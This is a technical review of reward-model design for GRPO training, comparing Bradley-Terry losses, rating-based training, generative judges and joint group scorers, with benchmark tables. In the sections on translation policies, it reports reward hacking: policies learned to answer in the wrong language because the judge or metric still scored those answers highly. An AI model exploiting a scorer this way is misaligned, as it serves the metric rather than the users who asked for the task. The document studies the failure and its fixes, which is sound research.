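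Developers can use held-out pairs to test whether the score gaps match the formula. When the gap is near 2, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating a reward model by this calibration, its accuracy on held-out pairs and its effect on the policy, instead of treating its raw scores as absolute values. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the reward model must pick the correct response from four for each prompt. A set of four is closer to a GRPO group than a pair is, but the test still checks only the choice of the best response.

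### Order consistency and a simpler classifier

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate probabilities at all. If developers use it to pick the best of several responses, any increasing transformation of the true value leads to the same choice. The model only has to satisfy

(r̂_a − r̂_b)(r_a − r_b) > 0

for every pair, where r̂ is the model's score and r is the true value. They call this property order consistency and treat the Bradley-Terry loss as one way to achieve it.

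The argument only partly applies to GRPO. As in the earlier outlier case, the second-best response can get a negative advantage even when the scores rank every response correctly. GRPO can therefore produce different policies from two order-consistent reward models.

Nobody observes the true order, so Sun and colleagues propose maximising agreement with the annotators. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more, and prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the labels also recovers most of the true order. But the guarantee needs very accurate labels. If 5% of labels are wrong and the model agrees with the other 95%, the proof guarantees the right order for at most about 11% of pairs, while guessing would get half right. The evidence for their proposal is therefore mainly experimental.

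Their alternative to Bradley-Terry splits each pair into two separate training examples, labeling the chosen response a winner and the rejected response a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to tell winners from losers one response at a time, and its logit (the output before conversion to a probability) serves as the score. This score estimates how likely a response is to beat a typical opponent rather than a particular one. The approach also allows standard methods such as boosted decision trees, which the paired structure of the Bradley-Terry loss rules out.

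The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model provided the gold reward, which was used to simulate annotators. A simulated annotator labelled a pair correctly with probability σ(β·Δr), where Δr is the difference in gold reward and β sets the annotator's skill. The researchers varied β to produce error rates from 5% to 38%, and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They then used each trained model to select the best of 500 responses per prompt and measured the gold reward of the selected responses.

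The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Both kinds of scorer were small models trained on fixed text embeddings, so a fully fine-tuned language model may behave differently. The test also scored each model on the response it ranked first among 500, whereas GRPO uses the scores of the whole group.

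### Pairs that look alike to the model

The Bradley-Terry loss has another weakness that affects pairs of similar responses. Its pressure to widen a gap depends only on the current gap, but the resulting change in the model's weights depends on something else as well. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse the standard design, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into a vector h and a linear layer computes the score as w·h + b. For one pair, the gradient with respect to w has length

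(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The change to w is proportional to both the prediction error and the distance between the two representations. If the model misorders two pairs by the same margin, but the representations in one pair are ten times as far apart, that pair changes w ten times as much. Under a smoothness assumption, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound on the change to the rest of the network that is proportional to the same distance.

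The pattern also held among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, where gradients were larger for pairs that were farther apart. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, the reasoning category had both the smallest average distance and the smallest gradients. The model's representations of a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are very different, but those of a correct program and a copy with one logical error are almost the same, so the model learns little from misranking the two programs.

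This matters for GRPO because one policy generates the whole group, and its responses may share most of their text. Such responses can still differ in quality, since one wrong step can make an otherwise good solution worthless.

The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

μ / (‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats this weight as fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the distance in the weight. Pairs closer together than average count for more, and pairs farther apart count for less. Xie and colleagues trained two small language models on each of two datasets. In all four cases, average accuracy on RewardBench rose, by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and accuracy on reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Some other categories got slightly worse. The running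 average proved essential: without it, accuracy for one model dropped to 67.8%, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary loss and 73.6% for the full method.

The correction also strengthens the effect of wrong labels on pairs of similar responses. Xie and colleagues note that in carefully curated data, the responses in such pairs often differ clearly in quality. Where annotators were guessing between two similar responses, giving the pair more weight could do harm.

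### What ratings add

A model trained on ratings learns to predict the grade of a single response, usually by minimising the squared difference between its score and the grade. Because annotators use one scale for every prompt, a score can be interpreted without comparing it to another. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, a helpfulness of 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful. Developers can use such a model to discard every response below a threshold, or to detect when all the responses in a group are poor. A Bradley-Terry model supports neither use, because its scores are not tied to a rating scale. The best one in Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65 on RewardBench.

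GRPO does not use the shared scale, so some of the errors that rating-based training corrects do not affect the policy. For example, squared error penalises a reward model that rates every response to a prompt one point too high.

A coarse scale also hides differences. Responses with true qualities of 2.6 and 3.4 both receive a 3 if annotators round to the nearest whole number. The reward model can still give them different scores, because its output is continuous, but it can't learn from those two labels which should be higher. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking the annotators of HelpSteer2 to compare responses as well as rate them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators showed a consistent preference.

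Accurate ratings do limit ranking errors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, state a lemma that connects the two. If MSE is the mean squared error of the scores, the average error in the predicted preference probability is at most

¼ · √(2 · MSE)

The ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid function, so an error in the score gap changes the probability by at most a quarter as much. The √2 requires that the score errors of the two responses are not negatively correlated, an assumption the lemma leaves out. If one score tends to be too high when the other is too low, the factor can rise to 2 and the bound to ½·√MSE.

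The lemma limits errors in probability, but a similar argument limits inversions. The model can reverse a pair whose true qualities differ by Δ only if its two score errors differ by at least Δ. Under the same assumption, the probability of this is at most 2·MSE/Δ², by Chebyshev's inequality. If the typical error is half a point, the MSE is 0.25, and the model inverts at most 12.5% of pairs two points apart and at most half of pairs one point apart. For pairs half a point apart, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. A low rating error therefore limits inversions between clearly different responses but guarantees little about the order of a group of similar ones.

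### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

Most comparisons of the two approaches use different data for each, which makes the effect of the training signal hard to isolate. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people normally judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and removed pairs where these three still differed widely or averaged to no preference. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

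"HelpSteer2-Preference" compares several losses for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model. The regular Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strong a preference is. The margin version subtracts the preference strength m from the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores inside the sigmoid, so stronger preferences require wider gaps. The scaled version multiplies the loss by m, as if a strong preference appeared in the data two or three times.

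| Training signal | RewardBench accuracy (%) | Chat-Hard category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, margin version | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled version | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then scaled version | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little if the loss uses all the information in them. The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to show that ratings are better, since an accuracy of 93% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs would have a standard error of about half a point if every pair counted equally. The model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which many developers use by default, scored 1.5 points lower than the model trained on helpfulness ratings.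 Most of that gap came from Chat-Hard and Safety, and the Bradley-Terry model scored 2.1 points higher on reasoning.

Training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best result in the table. Extrapolating the change in weights from the rating model to the final model raised the score to 94.1. The researchers used the extrapolated model to train a policy with REINFORCE, an older policy gradient algorithm, and four responses per prompt. Each response's baseline was the average score of the other three, which gives the Dr. GRPO advantage multiplied by 4/3. The policy's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. This shows that the combined reward model works well with group-relative updates, but the run did not include a comparison with reward models trained on only one kind of label.

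Zhang and colleagues combine the two signals in a single training run. One language model feeds two linear layers. The first learns from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second predicts ratings of several attributes. With a 2-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the comparison layer reached 71.0% on RewardBench, against 64.2% for a model trained on the comparisons alone. The rating layer also improved, from 55.8% to 65.4%. In PPO training on prompts like those in the reward model's training data, the gold reward kept rising with the joint model but eventually fell with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. However, the joint model learned from more labels than either baseline, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data.

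### Judges that learn from pairs and score responses alone

The reward models discussed so far compute a score with a linear layer. A generative judge can reason in writing before it gives a grade, but training one to grade single responses usually requires ratings, which cost more to collect than comparisons. A judge that compares pairs can be trained without ratings, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 comparisons. Several recent methods train a judge on comparisons, then use it to score each response independently.

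Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, do this with GRPO, so here the judge itself is the policy in training. For each pair of chosen and rejected responses, a training step runs as follows:

1. The judge reads the prompt and the chosen response, without the rejected one, and writes four critiques that each end in a score. It then does the same for the rejected response.
2. A score for the chosen response earns +1 if it exceeds the average score of the rejected response by more than a margin δ, and −1 otherwise.
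3. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it falls below the average score of the chosen response by more than δ, and −1 otherwise. A badly formatted critique of either response loses 0.5.
4. GRPO standardises the rewards separately for the two sets of four critiques and updates the judge.

Suppose the judge scores the chosen response 8, 7, 5 and 8, the rejected response's scores average 5.5, and δ is zero. The rewards are 1, 1, −1 and 1, and the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58. The update makes the critique that led to the 5 less likely. Once all four scores exceed 5.5, the rewards are equal and these critiques produce no further update. The judge is trained only on whether its scores put the two responses in the right order, and it is never given a correct score for either.

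Song and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry formula, the average of σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) over all pairs of scores, but training collapsed. Even when the order was already right, a score of 9 received a slightly higher reward than a score of 8. Standardisation turned this difference into an advantage of ordinary size, so the scores kept moving towards the extremes. Nearly tied groups cause the same problem for a policy. The +1 and −1 rewards avoid it because they don't depend on how far a score is past the threshold.

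To compare training signals, one study trained 32-billion-parameter models on the same 21,000 comparisons. It tested them on RM-Bench, which measures sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style bias, and on JudgeBench, which contains difficult response pairs in areas such as mathematics and coding.

| Model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error loss | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
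| Bradley-Terry loss | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM, scoring each response alone | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Generative judge, comparing pairs | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

The squared-error result is weak evidence against ratings, because the dataset contains preference strengths but no separately collected grades. The 5.5-point gap between IRPM and Bradley-Terry also has causes other than the training signal. The same language model averaged 72.9 as a judge without this training, and removing the written critique from a smaller IRPM judge lowered its average from 74.0 to 71.6.

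Whole-number grades produce ties, and GRPO gives tied responses the same advantage. IRPM gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging two scores per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. With eight scores, accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%, but scoring took eight times as much compute.

Song and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the judge's scores. Accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with one score per response, and to 56.6% with the average of four. The policy trained with single scores did better than one trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a Bradley-Terry model. But the two reward models also differed in base model and training data, so the result does not isolate the effect of the loss.

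*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure and adds a rubric that combines general criteria with criteria written for each prompt. It gives a reward of 1.2 when a score is on the correct side of the other response's average by up to two points, and 1.4 when the margin is larger. When a constant reward of 1.3 replaced these two levels, the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. This result is hard to reconcile with IRPM, where a reward with only two values was among the most stable designs. IRPM's margin δ, which grows with the strength of the preference, may explain some of the difference.

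The PaTaRM judge scored lower than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data on RewardBench (84.3% against 86.3%) but higher on RM-Bench (78.7% against 70.3%). Jian and colleagues also had both models choose the best of eight responses from a small language model. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a response beats that of a reference model, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model's 14.7%, and random choices 14.2%. When the responses came from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, both models' choices won about 59.9% of the time.

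*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) omits the critique. The model reads a response, and the probabilities that it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token form a distribution over ratings. Training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is strictly higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

P = Σ_s p_chosen(s) · [p_rejected(1) + … + p_rejected(s − 1)]

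Equal ratings add nothing to this sum, so the loss discourages ties. The model's score for a response is the average of the distribution, such as 6.8. Using the most probable digit instead created many ties and lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points. Replacing the loss with Bradley-Terry lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on the same base model.

Another version also uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie ranges of the scale to absolute quality. This gives the scores of a model trained mainly on comparisons some of the shared meaning that ratings provide.

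### Which signal gives the better order within a group

In tests with matched human labels, neither comparisons nor ratings clearly produced better rankings. Recording the strength of each preference and using it in the loss mattered more than choosing between comparisons and ratings, and using both worked best. A generative judge trained on comparisons may do better still, but results vary by benchmark. PaTaRM, one such judge, scored below a Bradley-Terry model on one set of pairs and eight points above it on another.

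Those benchmark pairs are also easier to order than many pairs in a GRPO group. RewardBench pairs refusals with compliant answers and bad responses with good ones, whereas all the responses in a group come from one policy. Sun and colleagues found that two randomly chosen responses from the same model differed about as little in gold reward as two picked from the middle of a ranking of ten. Reward models trained on such middle-ranked pairs often failed to improve the choice of response at all. Letting annotators compare responses to different prompts helped substantially, because those responses differed more in quality.

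Common methods of cleaning data make the mismatch worse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped pairs without a clear overall preference, and Song and colleagues dropped pairs in which one response was only slightly better. Dropping close pairs is reasonable because their labels are noisy, and the IRPM judge did better without those pairs. But the resulting models learned mostly from clear differences, while GRPO uses reward models to rank responses that may differ only slightly.

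Tests that choose the best of several responses are closer to GRPO than tests on pairs, and the two can favor different reward models. The ordinal reward study included 500 role-playing prompts with five to ten responses each. With mixed training data, a margin version of Bradley-Terry ordered 75.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.4% for the basic ordinal model. But the ordinal model put a good response first more often (54.1% against 53.4%). These differences are small, and the best-response test measures little about the order of the lower ranks, which also receive advantages. A developer choosing between training signals for GRPO therefore needs to compare the reward models on whole groups of responses from the policy being trained, including how they space their scores.

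## Scoring each response alone or the whole group together

A reward model may have to score each response separately, regardless of the labels it was trained on. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score, but the reward model itself doesn't compare the responses. A joint scorer takes the whole group as input, so it can base its scores on the differences between responses.

### How an independent judge loses the order

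A generative judge that grades one response at a time often gives several responses the highest grade. Yang and colleagues, who call this score saturation, measured it on seven sets of translations. When Gemini-2.5-Pro graded each translation alone, 28% to 64% of its grades were the maximum, depending on the set. When it graded whole groups, 22% to 40% were. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

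A maximum grade does harm only when responses of different quality in one group share it, because their order is then lost. A joint scorer that gives a 10 to the best of four translations and different lower grades to the rest has a saturation rate of 25% but no ties. If three get a 10 and the fourth an 8, the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, however much the three differ in quality. If all four get a 10, the policy learns nothing from their scores. A judge that supplements a checkable reward can lose the order in the same way. A lemma in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns models that write plans for another model to execute, shows that when the judge gives every plan the same score, the group is ranked only by each plan's probability of success.

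A judge can also apply different standards in separate calls. It writes a new assessment each time and may treat a skipped step as a serious gap in one response and as a harmless shortcut in the next. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested this by running the same judge four times on identical text, using 500 prompts about images with eight responses each. Independent scoring gave each response a score from 0 to 1. Joint scoring ranked only the responses with a correct final answer, and the researchers converted the ranks into rewards between −0.5 and 0.5. The average variance of a response's reward across the four runs was 0.026 for independent scoring and 0.016 for joint scoring.

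This result probably overstates the difference in stability. A group with fewer than two correct responses always gets a joint reward of zero, which lowers the average variance without making the judge more consistent. The effect on GRPO also depends on how the noise compares with the spread of scores within a group, which the test did not measure.

Some errors look plausible until a better response appears beside them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese notice that literally offers a "seven-five discount" on all meals, meaning that customers pay 75% of the price. One translation offered 75% off and the other 25% off. DeepSeek-R1 gave both translations a 10 when it scored them separately, but gave the first a 1 and the second a 10 when it scored them together. Gemini-2.5-Pro also failed to detect that a translation had left out part of an American court's name until it was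 given another translation with the full name.

The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is. They do show that a comparison depends on differences between the responses and on what the judge knows. The second translation draws attention to the number, but the judge still has to know which number is right. If both translations had offered 75% off, comparing them would have revealed nothing.

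### What a coarse scale costs

A judge can also fail to rank some responses because its scale has too few levels. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much ranking information a pass/fail score loses. They split an image prompt into K yes-or-no requirements and define an image's true quality as the number it satisfies. A pass/fail scorer passes only the images that satisfy all K.

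Let q_k be the share of images that satisfy exactly k requirements. Two randomly chosen images differ in quality with probability 1 − (q_0² + … + q_K²). The pass/fail score separates them only if one satisfies everything and the other does not, which has probability 2q_K(1 − q_K). The share of unequal pairs that it puts in the right order is therefore

2q_K(1 − q_K) / (1 − (q_0² + … + q_K²))

With five equally common quality levels, each q is 0.2, and the scorer correctly orders 0.32/0.80, or 40%, of the pairs with unequal quality. It ties the other 60% and inverts none.

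The same reasoning applies to any scale that merges neighbouring levels but keeps their order. The numerator becomes 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of responses at each score.

| Scores given to five equally common quality levels | Unequal pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Pass for the best level only | 40% |
| Pass for the best two levels | 60% |
| One top grade for the best three levels, separate grades for the other two | 70% |
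| A separate grade for each level | 100% |

GRPO loses less than one might expect from these figures. If a pass/fail score passes only the best level, its correlation with true quality in a very large group is 0.71, so the update keeps 71% of the gain from perfect scores. In groups of four it keeps 57% on average, partly because all four scores tie in 41% of groups. The update keeps more than 40% because the scorer separates the pairs that matter more, which differ by 2.5 levels on average, compared with 1.7 for the unequal pairs it ties.

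A pass/fail score loses more of the ordering on hard prompts. If only 5% of responses reach the top level and the rest are spread evenly over the other four, the score separates 12% of the pairs of responses at different levels.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained two image generators, using pass/fail rewards in some runs and graded rewards in others. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, pass/fail rewards raised one generator from 0.66 to 0.68 and the other from 0.68 to 0.70. Graded rewards raised them to 0.77 and 0.79. The graded judge had learned to check each requirement separately, so the finer scale may not explain the whole difference. Neither generator was trained with GRPO.

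### A judge trained to rank whole groups

GRRM, the joint scorer that Yang and colleagues built for machine translation, addresses both ties and missing context. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough to use during training. They took about 18,800 Chinese–English examples, sampled two to four translations of each source, and half the time added a human translation. Gemini-2.5-Pro then compared and scored the translations in each group, and the researchers trained GRRM to produce the same kind of written comparison, a ranking that may include ties, and a score for each translation.

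In the next stage, GRRM practised with reinforcement learning. It wrote eight verdicts on each group of translations and received a reward for each verdict with two parts:

- The ranking reward is the share of pairs whose predicted relation matches Gemini's, ties included.
- The score reward compares the gap between two scores with Gemini's gap for the same pair. An exact match earns 1, an error of one point 0.6, an error of two points 0.2, and anything larger nothing. The reward is the average over all pairs.

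Suppose Gemini scored three translations 10, 8 and 5, and GRRM scores them 9, 8 and 6. The order is right, so the ranking reward is 1. The gaps between pairs of scores are off by one, two and one points, so the score reward is 0.47 and the total is 1.47 out of 2. If the written ranking contradicts the scores, the total is zero. The score reward matters because GRPO uses the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

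Yang and colleagues compared GRRM with two other scorers based on Qwen2.5-7B, a Bradley-Terry model and an independent judge. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on pairs taken from Gemini's group scores. The judge was trained on grades Gemini gave to single translations, with a reinforcement learning reward that depended on how close its grade was to Gemini's.

Six test sets came from outside the training data. Five contained groups of two to four machine translations with human quality ratings. They covered Chinese–English in both directions and English into German and Russian. The sixth, Seed-X-Challenge, contained idioms, slang and specialist terms, and the scorer had to prefer an expert's translation to the best of four attempts by a weaker model.

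| Scorer | Reads | Five human-rated sets (%) | Seed-X-Challenge (%) | Average of all six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 39.1 | 44.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | one translation | 57.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | the group | 66.4 | 88.9 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one translation | 52.6 | 47.2 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | the group | 64.9 | 81.8 | 67.7 |
| Trained independent judge | one translation | 50.6 | 38.4 | 48.6 |
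| Bradley-Terry model | one translation | 62.8 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| GRRM | the group | 62.5 | 73.9 | 64.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both improved on all six sets when they scored the whole group together. These results are the best evidence for joint scoring, because only each judge's input and instructions changed.

The results from trained models are less clear. GRRM scored 16 points higher than the independent judge, but that judge had less accurate training labels and was trained to match grades instead of ordering translations. The Bradley-Terry model also scores one translation at a time, and it did as well as GRRM on the five human-rated sets. GRRM's higher average comes entirely from Seed-X-Challenge. An independent scorer can therefore order ordinary translations well if it is trained on comparisons and gives fine-grained scores. The benchmark results that Song and colleagues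 report for IRPM are consistent with this.

The accuracy measure also counts ties as errors, which is why the independent judge could score below random on Seed-X-Challenge. A tie between two translations gives GRPO no information about which is better, whereas an inversion pushes the policy towards the worse one. The errors behind the 38% accuracy could be mostly ties or mostly inversions.

Seeing another candidate was not enough by itself. Yang and colleagues tested MT-Ranker, which compares pairs of translations, and COMET-poly, which scores one translation with another as context. Both metrics use a second candidate but produce no written reasoning. Both reached about 66% on Seed-X-Challenge, better than the Bradley-Terry model, but averaged only 56.0% and 53.6% over all six sets. The researchers had to adapt both metrics to rank larger groups, which may have lowered their scores on those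 groups.

### The same scorers inside GRPO

Yang and colleagues then used each scorer to train a translation policy, starting from another copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had first been trained on Chinese–English examples with written reasoning. GRPO training used about 150,000 examples in ten languages and four translations per prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. They also ran GRPO with two established metrics that score each translation on its own: CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, and BLEURT, which uses one. The table shows scores from a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was given a human reference for each test translation.

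| Reward used in training | English to seven languages | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | Chinese to English, Seed-X-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 65.7 | 76.8 | 85.5 | 80.8 |
| Trained independent judge | 8.2 | 45.5 | 89.0 | 84.3 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 64.9 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| CometKiwi | 75.4 | 84.5 | 88.8 | 82.6 |
| BLEURT | 82.0 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 83.4 |
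| GRRM | 83.9 | 87.9 | 89.9 | 87.3 |

With the independent judge, the average score for translation from English into seven languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2. During training, the judge's own scores rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum. The policy had learned to answer in English when the prompt asked for another language, and the judge gave those answers high scores. Yang and colleagues report the same behaviour with the Bradley-Terry model, though its average fell by less than a point.

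This problem was hard to predict from the ranking tests. The Bradley-Terry model correctly ordered 58.1% of pairs for English into German and 66.1% for English into Russian, close to GRRM's 60.8% and 66.4%. The tests used the output of translation systems, which presumably wrote in the requested language, so they did not measure how a scorer would treat an English answer to a request for German.

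### A ranking failure or a shared blind spot

The wrong-language failure could arise in two ways. When a group contains both German and English responses, the scorer may make a ranking error by placing an English response above a correct German one. When every response is in English, even a perfect ranking can only reinforce the best English text.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, show both stages with MetricX, which scores each translation alone from −25 to 0. When the request was to translate a sentence into Chinese, MetricX gave a fluent Korean translation −2.36, higher than the −2.91 it gave a repetitive Chinese one. In a group with one Korean translation and three Chinese ones with these scores, the Korean translation would have an advantage of 1.73.

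Before training, 7.67% of the policy's translations were in the wrong language. GRPO with the metric alone raised this to 92.43%. If the rate was the same for every prompt, about 47% of groups of eight initially contained translations in both the right and the wrong language, and almost none were entirely in the wrong language. Ranking errors in the mixed groups must therefore have started the decline. By the end, about 53% of groups would contain no translation in the right language, so comparing responses within those groups could no longer correct the language error.

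The proposed fix was a program that identifies the language of each translation and assigns −25 to any in the wrong one. In the example, this changes the Korean translation's advantage from 1.73 to −1.73. With this rule, 3.96% of the output after training was in the wrong language. The rule also needs groups that contain both right-language and wrong-language translations to correct the policy. If all eight translations are in the wrong language, they all receive −25 and have zero advantage, so the update stops reinforcing them but doesn't push the policy back towards the right language.

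In Yang and colleagues' runs, most of the 76-point difference between GRRM and the independent judge probably comes from this missing check. Translation into English gives a rough estimate of the difference without that effect, since answering in English is correct there. In that direction, GRRM finished about one point above the independent judge and the Bradley-Terry model on ordinary text, and two to three points above them on Seed-X-Challenge. Ranking responses more accurately may matter more in other languages, because all three scorers had trained on Chinese and English.

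CometKiwi's results also suggest that independent scoring alone did not cause the collapse. CometKiwi scores one translation at a time without a reference, and training with it raised the average for the seven languages by almost ten points.

The starting policy also mattered. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy that did not write out its reasoning and had already learned from all ten languages. On the seven-language test, it started at 75.3 and rose to 78.2 with the Bradley-Terry model and 78.9 with GRRM, but still fell to 7.1 with the independent judge. One possible explanation for the Bradley-Terry result is that this policy rarely answered in the wrong language, so there were few such answers to reward.

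### A policy that ranks its own group

GRRM has to run alongside the policy as a second model. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate scorer and has the policy rank its own responses. For an open-ended prompt, the policy writes eight responses. The training code puts all eight into a new prompt, and the policy writes a score for each one, which GRPO uses as its reward.

A model that grades itself could drift towards whatever it already prefers, so training also includes groups of responses whose order is known from preference data. The model writes several sets of scores for each group, and the reward for each set is Kendall's tau between its scores and the known order. Tied pairs add nothing, so giving every response the same score gets zero reward. The rest of the training data is mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The model trains only on checkable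 problems and known rankings for the first 100 steps, then begins to score its own open-ended responses.

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO, run with each of two separate reward models trained on preference data. One reward model scored each response alone, and the other took several responses together and generated a score for each. When training started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, GRPO scored 36.4 with the independent scorer and 42.2 with the joint scorer, and URPO scored 44.8. When training started from a checkpoint that had already learned to follow instructions, the scores were 28.3, 39.4 and 42.4, in the same order.

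A separate joint scorer therefore achieved most of URPO's lead over the independent scorer, though it differed from the independent scorer in its written output as well as in reading several responses together. The rest of the lead may come from self-scoring or from the wider mix of training tasks.

URPO also scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the separate joint scorer. The 85.2% comes from a run without open-ended prompts, which scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, so the two headline results belong to different models. A run without preference data scored 62.4% on RewardBench, not far above the base model's 57.2%, which shows that the model needed preference data to learn to judge well.

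### Costs of joint scoring

Group size is the most immediate limit on scoring responses together. GRRM was trained on groups of two to four, and Yang and colleagues warn that its accuracy may fall in much larger ones. They trained their policy with groups of four, whereas DeepSeekMath used 64. Long responses tighten the limit because the whole group has to fit in the judge's input. In URPO, eight responses of up to 4,096 tokens each can take up about 33,000 tokens. Splitting a large group into smaller ones doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each response's score depends on which others the judge sees with it. Song and colleagues cite this dependence as a reason to score each response alone.

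The order of the responses in the prompt can also affect the result. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges produced 15,000 rankings of five responses. A response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the prompt, whereas an unbiased judge would give each position 20%. Even a rate of exactly 20% at every position would not prove that the rankings are stable. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that reducing such position preferences is not enough to make rankings consistent when the same candidates are reordered. That study concerned product recommendations, but a joint judge faces the same problem.

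Position effects usually do less damage in GRPO than in an evaluation that always lists systems in the same order. All the responses in a group come from one policy, so position normally has nothing to do with content, and the bias adds noise that the policy can't exploit. This changes if the training code lists responses in the order they finish, because short responses then come first. Shuffling the responses avoids the problem. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, does this for its joint judge. That judge converts first to fourth place into scores of 4 to 1, so using those scores in GRPO would produce full-sized advantages even for four identical responses. A joint judge used for training therefore needs to be able to declare ties.

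Judges that score each response alone also have order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed the order of the rubric criteria and found that even the least biased judge picked a different best response for 21% to 38% of prompts.

A joint judge writes one assessment for the whole group, while an independent generative judge writes one for each response. The joint judge often writes less text in total, but it can't start until the last response in the group is finished. A Bradley-Terry model uses less compute than either because it computes its score without writing any text.

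Joint scores also lack an absolute standard. Yang and colleagues note that GRRM may give a high score to the best translation in a group where all are poor. GRPO already has this weakness with independent scores because it subtracts the group mean, but absolute scores can still help. They can be the same for equally unacceptable responses, which makes the advantages zero. They can also keep updates small when responses barely differ, provided GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A joint scorer that draws finer distinctions within a close group may enlarge those differences. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the scores for three nearly equivalent headlines went from 10, 10 and 10 to 10, 9 and 8.

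Where a program can check the answer, the check can supply the absolute standard that a ranking lacks. In Jia and colleagues' method, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets 1 plus an adjustment between −0.5 and 0.5. The adjustment comes from the judge's ranking of the correct responses and averages zero across them. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last. Their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the mean of the whole group is 0.5. A's advantage is 1.79, B and C each get 0.89, and the wrong responses each get −0.89. D's advantage is zero, so it isn't reinforced, but a correct response always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

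Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, with this reward and several alternatives. They mainly measured the share of test questions that the model answered correctly with written reasoning that supported the answer. This share was 47.4% with the answer check alone, 52.3% with an independent judge added, and 54.7% with the joint ranking. Three other ways of converting the ranks into rewards all gave at least 53.2%.

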